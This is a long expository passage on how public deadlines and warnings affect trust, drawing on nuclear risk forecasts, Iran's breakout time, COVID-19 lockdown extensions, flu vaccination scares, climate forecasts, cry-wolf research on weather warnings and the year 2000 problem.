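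Respondents probably chose these numbers to express general unease rather than calculating the risk over a period of time. In the first survey, the model's estimate was 50 out of 100 for an 18-year-old and 33 for an 80-year-old. An 18-year-old can expect to live about 60 more years, so 50% implies a risk of about 1% a year. An 80-year-old can expect about nine, so 33% implies more than 4% a year. Older people may think the yearly danger is four times as high, but general unease is the more likely explanation. The most common answer in both surveys was 50, which people often choose when they have no idea.

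### Events, warnings and the freeze movement

Concern varied much more than perceived risk did. In 1992 Schatz and Fiske reviewed research from several countries and found that concern about nuclear war had risen in the early 1980s and declined later in the decade.

The rise in public concern followed several alarming events. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe. Ronald Reagan won the presidency the next year on a promise to build up American forces. The Bulletin moved the Clock from seven minutes to four in January 1981, but it was reacting to the same events as the public.

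The movement in the United States also had a demand that could be stated in one sentence. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could sign a petition for the freeze, vote for it in a local referendum or ask a candidate about it. In 1982 most of the states that held a referendum on the freeze approved it, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour.

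The largest demonstration of the decade took place in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. Spyscape's *In the Midnight Hour* puts the crowd at one million and dates the Clock's three-minute setting, its closest to midnight that decade, to the same year. The Bulletin didn't move the Clock to three minutes until 1984, about a year and a half after the march, so the new setting cannot have caused the protest.

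About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983. William Adams and colleagues polled people by telephone just before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in opinions on nuclear policy. Other researchers found that viewers thought more about nuclear war, at least for a while. The polls may have understated the film's influence, because weeks of publicity and years of debate about the freeze preceded the first interviews.

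Concern then fell, although the number of weapons did not. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in 1986. By then Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, were meeting regularly, and in December 1987 they agreed to eliminate all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Concern had also fallen after a 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. The campaign against radioactive fallout had demanded an end to these tests, and it shrank after the treaty, while the stockpile went on to double.

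A concrete demand can therefore organise concern and also end it once governments meet the demand. The freeze movement never won a freeze, but it may have affected policy in other ways. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits public opposition in Western Europe with inspiring the 1987 treaty. Supporters of NATO's policy argue that the new missiles forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. Both could be right, and the timing alone is not enough to tell.

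Search data from the war in Ukraine support the view that events matter more than warnings. In January 2022 the Bulletin left the Clock at 100 seconds. Google searches for "nuclear war" in Italy peaked on 24 February, the day Russia invaded. They halved by mid-March, fell to a fifth of the peak by mid-April and were back to normal in July, although the war continued. The Bulletin moved the Clock to 90 seconds in January 2023.

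Most likely, events raised public concern and the freeze movement turned some of it into political pressure. The Clock mainly reflected the danger that people were already reacting to. The evidence for this is the order of events in a handful of countries, which doesn't rule out that decades of warnings made the public more ready to respond to those events.

### Snow's ten years

In a speech to American scientists in December 1960, the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow predicted what would happen without an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons. He said the arms race would speed up, China and several other countries would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. Snow called this a certainty and said an agreement carried only a risk.

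No nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident between the forecast and the end of 1970, so the forecast was wrong as an event deadline. Two American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs did crash, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Snow's forecast was conditional, and its condition was only partly met. The superpowers signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests in 1963, and many countries signed one against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. The superpowers' arsenals kept growing and China tested a bomb in 1964, but far fewer countries acquired one than experts had feared. There is no good evidence that Snow's speech brought about either treaty, though his supporters could call it a self-defeating forecast.

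The ten years without a nuclear explosion disprove Snow's claim of certainty, but they are weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the chance of an explosion had been 5% every year, which most people would consider intolerable, ten years would still have passed without one about 60% of the time. Had Snow estimated 5% a year, the 1960s would have given no one reason to call him wrong. Because he claimed certainty instead, his failed prediction made a serious danger look like a false alarm.

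### How long Iran would need

Politicians and officials have said since the early 1990s that Iran was years or months from a nuclear weapon. In 1992 the Israeli politician Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran was three to five years from being able to produce one, and Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, said it would have one by 1999. Such statements include three different kinds of claim, though critics often list them together as a series of failed predictions.

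| Claim | When the time starts | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks | When Iran decides to make it | Iran tries and takes much longer |
| Iran could build a usable weapon within a year | When Iran decides to build it | Iran tries and takes much longer |
| Iran will have a weapon by 1999 | On the day of the forecast | 1999 ends without a weapon |

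Only the last is an event deadline, and Peres's date passed without a weapon. The time needed to make the material is known as the breakout time. It works like the time left on a carbon clock:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed / work the centrifuges do per day

Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% for a weapon. About 99% of this work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%, so a plant that would need a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb from natural uranium could do it in about four days from 60%. A country can therefore reduce its breakout time, the time it needs to produce that much material, to days without having decided to build a bomb. It would still have to turn the material into a working weapon, which experts usually expect to take months or longer.

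Officials can say "a few weeks" year after year and be right each time, because the period never starts. To the public, it sounds like a deadline that keeps moving. Netanyahu's 2012 speech to the United Nations made the confusion easy because he held up a cartoon of a bomb while making a claim mostly about material. He said that by the next spring or summer Iran could finish the middle stage of enrichment, after which it would need only months or weeks to have enough uranium for a bomb.

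The difference has greatly affected policy. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in 2003, but would probably be able to make enough uranium for one between 2010 and 2015. President George W. Bush later wrote that the first finding had made it very hard to justify a military attack, although the second gave no reassurance about Iran's capability.

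The 2015 nuclear agreement turned breakout time into a target. American negotiators wanted to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to detect an attempt and respond. To do this, the agreement required Iran to give up most of its enriched uranium and run far fewer centrifuges. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

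In March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that US intelligence agencies still did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Three months later Israel attacked Iran, and Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a weapon within a year or even a few months. Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment, said that Iran had been very close to a weapon, and ordered American strikes on three nuclear sites. The two positions conflicted less than they seemed to, because Iran could be close to having the material for a weapon without having decided to build one. Whether capability or intent should justify a war is a political question that breakout estimates cannot resolve.

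The early warnings about an Iranian bomb may have been justified even though Iran has not built one. Sabotage, sanctions, the 2015 agreement and the strikes all aimed to delay a bomb, and some of them clearly slowed enrichment. These measures may not have prevented a bomb, however, because Iran's leaders may never have decided to build one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote in January 2026 that it was still unclear whether the 2025 strikes had constrained Iran's efforts or persuaded it to pursue a weapon in secret. The strikes also made the breakout time harder to estimate, because at the end of 2025 international inspectors could not verify how much of Iran's 60% enriched uranium had survived or where it was.

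## Pandemic dates that were extended or proved wrong

Pandemic dates were tested quickly, unlike estimates of Iran's breakout time, which could stand for decades without a test. In the spring of 2020, governments announced when restrictions on daily life would end, and within weeks people could see whether they had. Earlier influenza scares, in 1976 and 2009, show what happened when a feared outbreak did not come or was milder than expected.

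### Restrictions with an end date

The White House issued its "15 Days to Slow the Spread" guidelines on 16 March 2020. On 24 March President Trump said he hoped to reopen the country by Easter (12 April), but on 29 March he extended the guidelines to 30 April. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, wrote in her 2022 memoir that she began looking for ways to extend the 15 days as soon as the administration had agreed to them. The guidelines were advisory. The binding orders came from the states, and California's stay-at-home order of 19 March had no end date.

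In Britain, Prime Minister Boris Johnson said on 19 March that the country could "turn the tide" within 12 weeks if people followed the government's advice. This was an event deadline, but the event was vague. When the 12 weeks ended on 11 June, infections were far below their April peak, so the tide had turned in one sense. But the epidemic was not over, and England began a second national lockdown on 5 November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* found that all four of the country's governments entered the first lockdown without a strategy for when or how to leave it.

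Italy moved its dates most often. *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures* (Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues, 2023) includes a chronology.

| Announced in 2020 | Measure | To last until |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Schools closed nationwide | 15 March |
| 9 March | National lockdown, with schools closed for longer | 3 April |
| 11 March | Most shops, restaurants and bars closed | 25 March |
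| 22 March | All non-essential economic activity suspended | 3 April |
| 1 April | Lockdown extended | 13 April |
| 10 April | Lockdown extended again | 3 May |
| 13 May | Schools to stay closed | September |

A lockdown announced for less than four weeks lasted eight, and the government began to relax it on 4 May.

### What Italians said they would do

Briscese and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Italians during the lockdown, with 894 respondents on 18–20 March, 891 on 8–10 April and 912 on 22–24 April. In each survey, they first reminded respondents of the official end date and asked whether they expected the measures to end then or the government to extend them by a few weeks, by a few months or indefinitely. Respondents then considered each possible extension, in random order, and said whether they would isolate themselves more, less or as much as before.

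In March, only 2.8% of respondents expected the lockdown to end on 3 April as announced, and 34% expected an indefinite extension. By late April, the official end date was 3 May, and nearly 40% expected the lockdown to end then.

In every scenario, between 63% and 70% of respondents said they would isolate as much as before. About 17% said they would isolate more, however long the extension. The share who said they would isolate less rose from 12.4% for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5% for an indefinite one.

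Responses to an extension also depended on what people had expected. Suppose that, when an extension matches expectations, 10 people would isolate less for every 70 who would carry on unchanged. The study's estimates imply that the 10 would rise to about 15 for every 70 if the extension were longer than expected, and to about 20 if it were much longer. The reaction was strongest among people who had expected the lockdown to end on the official date. An extension shorter than expected had little or no effect.

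Briscese and colleagues explain this asymmetry with reference points. People judge an outcome against what they expected, and a loss usually affects them more than a gain of the same size. An extension from 13 April to 3 May is a loss of three weeks for someone who had expected to be free on 13 April, but a gain of a month for someone who had expected to stay at home until June. Another possible explanation is that people try harder as a goal gets closer, so moving it away discourages them. An extension might also make people think the government has lost control, and they would then comply less because they trust it less.

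*Compliance with COVID-19 Social-Distancing Measures in Italy*, a working paper by Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues based on the first of three surveys, reported that people were more willing to increase their isolation if an extension was shorter than they had expected. When the analysis included all three surveys, this effect was small and mostly not statistically significant. A government that announced a long lockdown, planning to end it early, would therefore have little reason to expect extra compliance.

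The researchers could not assign expectations at random, so people who expected an early end may have differed in other ways, such as taking the virus less seriously. The results hardly changed when the analysis accounted for fear of infection, which only the first survey measured, or for how carefully people were already isolating. They were weaker but still present when the analysis separated the effect of surprise from the effect of expecting an early end.

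Even after accounting for surprise, people in the third survey were considerably more likely than those in the first to say they would isolate less, so surprise was not the only influence. Other research suggests that people dislike long restrictions even when they expect them to be long. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which a longer duration reduced acceptance of a lockdown more than stricter rules did.

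### From intentions to behaviour

All these answers were stated intentions about hypothetical extensions. Briscese and colleagues also studied what Italians did, using location data from about 170,000 mobile phones to measure how often users came within 50 metres of each other. Proximity fell steeply when the lockdown began and stayed near zero for some weeks, including after the first extension, but rose after the second extension.

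The study argues that surprise helps explain the difference, because people had expected the first extension and later came to expect an early end. The timing fits this explanation poorly. In the survey that finished on the day of the second extension, 71% expected the government to extend the lockdown by a few weeks, and it was extended by just under three. The people who expected the lockdown to end on time appeared mainly in the third survey, after the last extension. Warmer weather and falling cases and deaths, which the study also mentions, are at least as plausible explanations for the rise.

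The Italian study is therefore reasonable evidence that failing to keep an announced date reduces people's stated willingness to comply, but weak evidence that it changed what Italians did.

### Whether people tire of restrictions

Before imposing any lockdown, British officials worried about how long people would comply with one. On 9 March 2020 Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said that if restrictions began too early, people would "understandably get fatigued" and find them hard to sustain. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, made a similar argument three days later. If they were right, a lockdown had an unstated deadline, after which it would stop working.

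Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, tried to find out where the idea of behavioural fatigue came from. The government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, recorded in its minutes on 13 March that the evidence was "not strong but the effect is intuitive". Members of its behavioural science subgroup, SPI-B, said they had not suggested the idea. One of them, Robert West, said it was not a term from behavioural science, according to Wood (2020), in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*. Press reports pointed to the Behavioural Insights Team, often called the "nudge unit", which denied being the source and later described decisions based on the concept as at odds with behavioural science. Another report traced the idea to Whitty's experience of patients who did not finish their prescriptions.

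By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists, including Harvey, had signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence, but it published none. Harvey searched research on earlier epidemics and found little evidence of fatigue. In Hong Kong, social distancing declined during the 2009 influenza pandemic, but so did people's fear of infection, which could explain the decline instead. In Canada, some people quarantined during the 2003 SARS outbreak stayed in isolation after their release date.

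The dispute was partly about definitions. Harvey used "fatigue" only for something like a tired muscle, which weakens with use and recovers with rest. By that definition, people who stop complying because they miss their friends, or because the danger seems to have passed, are not fatigued. A government planning a lockdown might reasonably reply that it needs to know whether compliance will fall, whatever the cause.

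The best data on that question are in Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*. They combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with mobile phone data from 124, covering March to December 2020. They adjusted for the strictness of government policy so that a fall in adherence would not simply reflect looser rules.

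Physical distancing did fall. Five to six months after the first compulsory measures, people rated how often they avoided gatherings 0.68 points lower on a five-point scale than in the first month. Two months later, the gap had narrowed to 0.54 points. The phone data showed a similar decline and partial recovery. Mask wearing rose throughout and ended about one point higher than in the first month.

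A general exhaustion with rules would have reduced both mask-wearing and distancing. The contrast suggests that the burden of each behaviour matters, since a mask is a small nuisance that people get used to, while the strain of staying away from other people accumulates. Financial pressure alone does not explain the fall in distancing, because the fall was larger in rich countries than in poor ones. Petherick and colleagues also considered changes in perceived risk, weaker enforcement and psychological fatigue, but concluded that their data could not separate these causes.

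Distancing declined less in countries where people tend to trust one another, but trust in institutions made almost no difference. The first result resembles that of the collective-risk games, in which players contributed when they expected others to. The trust ratings came from surveys that did not track how trust changed as governments moved their dates, so the results do not show that broken promises are harmless.

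Other studies differ on how much people tired of pandemic measures. *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* (Michie and West, October 2020) reported no decline in British compliance that looked like fatigue. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a Dutch study of 20,475 people, found that adherence was mostly stable between December 2020 and March 2022. But *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, which used surveys in Denmark and Germany, found that people who felt more weary of the recommendations followed them less. In an accompanying experiment with 1,584 people, increasing this weariness lowered their intention to comply.

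Together, these results support a gradual decline in the most demanding behaviours, not the fear that people would comply for a few weeks and then give up just as the epidemic peaked. Delaying lockdown because of that fear could have led to many deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. How much the fear contributed to the delay is unknown. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, pointed out that SAGE did not recommend a lockdown until shortly before 23 March, so the fear may only have delayed serious discussion of one.

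### The epidemic that did not come in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a strain of swine flu that scientists thought was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that about 200 others on the base had caught it. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole US population. President Gerald Ford announced the vaccination programme on 24 March.

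The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reconstructed these decisions from documents and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study commissioned by the next administration. It shows how officials turned a probability into a dated prediction. In his memorandum, Sencer described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu in the winter of 1976–77. Within days, the health secretary wrote to the White House budget director that an epidemic was coming in the autumn and that projections were for a million American deaths in 1976.

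Neustadt and Fineberg accepted that preparing for an epidemic was sensible but criticised officials for deciding too much at once. The government had to order the vaccine in the spring to have it by the autumn, but it could have waited to see whether the virus spread before deciding to inject everyone. Officials also did not say in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. The programme went ahead even though the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak.

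Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By then more than 40 million Americans, about a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine, though the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Later studies put the added risk of the syndrome at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

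Evidence for the common claim that the affair damaged Americans' trust in vaccines for decades is mostly anecdotal. Neustadt and Fineberg faulted officials for neglecting their institutions' long-term credibility, but they did not measure public trust before and after. The share of Americans aged 65 and over who got a flu vaccine still rose from about a third in 1989 to more than 60% in 1997. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay for the vaccine during that period, so the increase is weak evidence about trust.

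Even a clear drop in trust would be hard to attribute to the false forecast, because the public learned at about the same time that the epidemic had not come and that the vaccine had injured people. If the vaccine had had no side effects, the government might have looked merely overcautious.

### The milder pandemic of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, after a new H1N1 virus had spread through several regions. The virus spread worldwide, so the declaration was correct by the WHO's criteria, which were based on spread rather than severity. Many people, however, took "pandemic" to mean mass death. In July, the British government published planning figures of up to 65,000 deaths, while an official review the following year counted 457.

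Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. In June 2010 an investigation in the British Medical Journal reported that experts who helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had financial ties to drug companies, and a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticised the organisation for secrecy and causing unjustified fear. In 2011 an independent review committee, appointed by the WHO and chaired by Fineberg, reported that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions, but it faulted the WHO for failing to convey severity properly and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers confidential.

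France has the clearest evidence of later harm. The government ordered 94 million vaccine doses, but only about 8% of the population received one. In national health surveys, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from about 10% in 2005 to nearly 40% in 2010, although many of them objected specifically to the pandemic vaccine. Seasonal flu vaccination among people at high risk fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52% the next winter, and continued to decline.

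In the United States, overall seasonal flu vaccination rose slightly between the same two winters. The same virus and the same WHO declaration preceded opposite trends, so the false alarm cannot have had a uniform effect. French opposition also grew while the vaccination campaign was still under way, amid disputes about its cost and the vaccine's safety. In August 2010, Finland and Sweden reported cases of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in people who had received one of the European vaccines. As in 1976, it is hard to separate distrust of the forecast from distrust of the vaccine. Whether false alarms generally weaken the response to later warnings (the cry-wolf effect) is a question for research on repeated warnings.

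### Dates with conditions attached

Governments learned to give reasons for their dates. On 16 April 2020 the White House published criteria for reopening, including a downward trend in cases over 14 days. In England, the government's plan of February 2021 set out four steps for ending the third lockdown. Each step had an earliest date and depended on four tests: the progress of vaccination, the vaccines' effectiveness, pressure on hospitals and the risk from new variants. The steps were at least five weeks apart so that the government could review data on the effects of one before deciding on the next.

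Behavioural scientists had advised something close to this. SPI-B's *Behavioural and social considerations when reducing restrictions* (2021) recommended maintaining trust by defining criteria for what could resume, and making changes in sequence with time to analyse the effects of each. Briscese and colleagues likewise suggested that governments say from the start that they may extend restrictions, and which indicators they will use to decide.

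The plan's last step was due no earlier than 21 June 2021. When the more transmissible Delta variant spread, the government postponed it to 19 July. The delay was consistent with the plan, because a test for taking the step had not been met. But newspapers had been calling 21 June "Freedom Day" for months, so many people had probably mistaken the earliest date for the expected one.

When officials attach a measured condition to a date, people know in advance why the date might move, and officials have a reason to stop as well as to continue, which the 1976 programme lacked. There is no direct evidence that this also preserves compliance, because the Italian surveys did not test an extension with stated criteria. The closest option they tested was an indefinite extension for as long as the authorities considered it necessary, and that was the one for which most people said they would isolate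 less. It was also the longest extension, so the result is not evidence against conditions in general. But it gives no reason to think people will accept an open-ended restriction more readily than a date if they cannot check the condition themselves.

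## What happens to trust when a deadline passes

England's 2021 plan set out in advance why a date might move. Most public deadlines come without such an explanation, so people must decide for themselves what it means when one passes. The predicted event may not have happened, as with C. P. Snow's nuclear explosion. People may have missed a target for action while daily life went on, as is happening with the 1.5°C limit. Or they may have prevented the harm, as programmers did, at least in part, with the year 2000 computer problem. A passed date counts against the forecaster only when the predicted event didn't happen and prevention doesn't explain why. But people who remember only the date cannot tell these cases apart if the day itself seems ordinary.

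### Expired forecasts of climate catastrophe

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed 79 forecasts of climate-related catastrophe, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of them (61%) had passed uneventfully. About 43% of the 79 did not mention any uncertainty about the date.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a press release about the study, the 11 forecasts made before 2000 looked 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 later ones 21 years. This makes catastrophe seem permanently two decades away. But many different people made these forecasts, so the steady average does not mean they all kept moving their dates.

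Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online, as measured by the number of search results. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and other forecasters in fewer than half of theirs. Rode said the most visible forecasters were therefore often the least qualified. Fame may explain part of this pattern, since the media report a prince's climate forecasts whether or not he mentions uncertainty.

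Rode and Fischbeck argued that repeated failed forecasts can undermine public trust in climate science, but they did not measure anyone's trust before or after a date passed. They counted forecasts and search results, which cannot show how many people noticed the failures, although opponents of climate policy publish lists of them.

Fischbeck said that all the expired forecasts were wrong. That is fair for event deadlines, but some well-known climate warnings are action deadlines. In March 2009, for example, Prince Charles said that the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. The 100 months ended in 2017. The absence of a catastrophe that year did not prove him wrong, because he had given a deadline for preventing one.

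### Tornado and hurricane warnings

Weather warnings provide better evidence on the cry-wolf effect. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, after adjusting for other factors. The study did not measure whether people ignored the warnings.

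For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people within a month of severe weather in their area. In counties where the share of false alarms was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. Someone who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of acting would have a 55% chance. Only about 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part, so the sample may not have been typical.

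*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, did not find this effect. It used a 2016 survey of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. Neither the county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action. The sample was large enough to make a false negative unlikely. The results imply that a 10-point increase in the share of false alarms reduced the odds of acting by about 6% at most.

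People in both studies greatly underestimated how often warnings were false. Respondents in Lim and colleagues' study estimated 39% on average, but the actual rate in their counties was about 87%. In both studies, people's estimates had little or no relation to the actual rate.

The effect of these estimates is also unclear. Trainor and colleagues found that they made no difference to behaviour. A study of flood warnings summarised by PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. Lim and colleagues found the opposite for tornadoes. However, they also found more protective action among people who rated warnings as more accurate, so some respondents may simply have given high answers to every question.

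In two South Carolina towns, more residents evacuated for a second hurricane after a false alarm for the first, although false alarms might be expected to do more harm when people have to leave home than when they spend a few minutes in a shelter. In 1996 the state's governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presented a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Fran. Of the residents they interviewed in the two towns, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran.

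Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left for it if Bertha had struck, so the increase does not prove that the first false alarm did no harm. The reasons people gave are more informative. Of those who said they would not leave for another hurricane, only a few mentioned false alarms, while many thought their homes were safe. In this group, 81% had stayed home for both storms.

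Dow nevertheless concluded that officials had lost credibility. Only 6–8% of respondents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel. But the researchers had no survey from before Bertha, and residents may never have relied much on the governor. The results are better evidence that people can evacuate without trusting official advice than that false alarms destroyed their trust.

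### Experiments with false alarms

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms without changing anything else. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, they could pay $1,000 in game money to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised some groups to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, and others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. The roads froze on 18 nights in every group.

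| Computer advised salting at | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Average trust (1 to 6) | Agreement with advice (1.00 = same as people not shown it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The best policy was to salt when the chance of freezing reached 20%, since the expected penalty then equals the cost of salting. Raising the computer's threshold to 30% eliminated 11 false alarms but did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. At 40%, trust was as high as in any group, but the advice did not affect what people did, perhaps because most freezes came without a warning. Telling participants the chance of freezing along with the advice worked better than reducing false alarms, because it improved both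 compliance and decisions.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, found a small cry-wolf effect in an online experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten seasons, participants could use 500 points to buy protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, more than half of the warnings in one group were false, compared with about a quarter in the control group. Everyone then received an accurate forecast for the tenth season. Among those who received a warning, the group with more false alarms offered 305 points, while the control group offered 330.

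Early false alarms reduced people's final offers about as much as recent ones did, so the effect did not fade within the experiment. But people in both groups still offered more when the forecast probability was higher, and that probability affected their offers more than their history of false alarms did.

The form of a warning also affects how much false alarms weaken it. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had 240 students choose 100 times between paying a fixed cost and risking a larger loss. Each student was given the probability of the loss, firm advice, both or neither. Firm advice was better at keeping students to the choice that was usually right, but probabilities were better at persuading them to depart from it, which is what a warning has to do. False alarms weakened firm advice more, which Bolton and Katok attributed to its false certainty. Giving students both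 captured most of the benefits of each.

### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies compare different places. A rural county with poor radar coverage might have more false alarms and also be further from a hospital. Its tornadoes would then kill more people even if everyone obeyed the warnings. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only if researchers have measured them, which is a reason to give more weight to the experiments. Those found a real but small effect, which would be easy to miss or exaggerate in data from real disasters.

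The range of false alarm rates also matters. For about 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents, every recent tornado warning in their county had been false. If people mainly distinguish warnings that are usually right from those that are usually wrong, a rise in the false alarm rate from 80% to 100% may make little difference.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, while 35% described an unjustified one. People may forgive only the first kind. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) pointed out that small differences in tides or the shape of the coast can make a storm much more damaging in one place than in the next. Residents of an undamaged street may therefore remember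 an accurate storm warning as false.

A false alarm can also be welcome. Lim and colleagues' respondents said they felt much more relief and gratitude when a tornado did not come, and no more anger. Repeated false alarms may reduce this goodwill. Carnation, Washington, lies below a large dam, and the siren that warns of dam failure has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would probably panic but wait to find out whether the danger was real. A survey that recorded only whether she eventually acted could miss this delay.

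These studies are an imperfect guide to public deadlines. Weather forecasters issue many warnings, and people soon see some of them come true. A person may hear only a few dated warnings of global catastrophe in a lifetime and wait decades to see whether each comes true. As Rode said, people can only observe forecasts of the end of the world when they fail. A source that makes only such forecasts therefore never gets the successes that help a weather service keep its audience.

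### How much one failed prediction should matter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, shows how a rational listener might respond to a failed prediction. Suppose a listener is 70% sure that a source is reliable. When a reliable source makes a firm prediction, it comes true 80% of the time and fails 20% of the time. An unreliable source's predicted events happen only 10% of the time, so its predictions fail 90% of the time. After one failure, the listener's confidence in the source is

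(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 34%

Now suppose the source had said that the event had a 30% chance of happening. If the source is reliable, there was a 70% chance that nothing would happen, so the result is much less surprising:

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.49 / 0.76 ≈ 64%

| What the source said | Confidence before | If the event does not happen | If it happens |
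|---|---|---|---|
| It will happen | 70% | 34% | 95% |
| It has a 30% chance of happening | 70% | 64% | 88% |

On these assumptions, one failed firm prediction damages trust as much as six 30% forecasts of events that don't happen. A firm prediction does slightly better if the event happens, but that advantage is too small to justify the risk for a source that believes the chance is only 30%.

The calculation also supports Rode and Fischbeck's advice to make smaller, shorter-term predictions, since a source that predicts only distant catastrophes has no opportunity to regain trust by being right. If the source whose credibility fell to 34% then made a firm prediction that came true, the listener's confidence in it would rise to about 81%.

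There is some evidence that listeners take a stated probability into account, though they may forget it or hear "30%" as "it will happen". Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, studied the opposite case, in which something happens after a forecaster has called it unlikely. Forecasters lost less credibility if they had given a number, such as "20% likelihood" or "10–30% likelihood", than if they had used only the word "unlikely". The range protected their credibility as well as the single figure did, which is useful for forecasters who cannot honestly give a precise probability.

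### The year 2000 problem

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. The best-known example is the year 2000 computer problem. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. A program that calculated someone's age or the interest on a loan could give a wrong answer or stop working. The date was certain, but nobody knew how serious the consequences would be.

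Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing the faults. In 1999 the US Department of Commerce put the cost to the United States at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates commonly range from $300 billion to $600 billion, although some of this money replaced systems that were due for replacement soon anyway.

Some failures still occurred. In the last days of December 1999, card terminals in British shops began rejecting payments because they checked dates several days ahead. On New Year's Eve, the Pentagon could not process data from some reconnaissance satellites for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But power grids, banks and air traffic control kept working, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax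 or that fixing it had been a waste of money.

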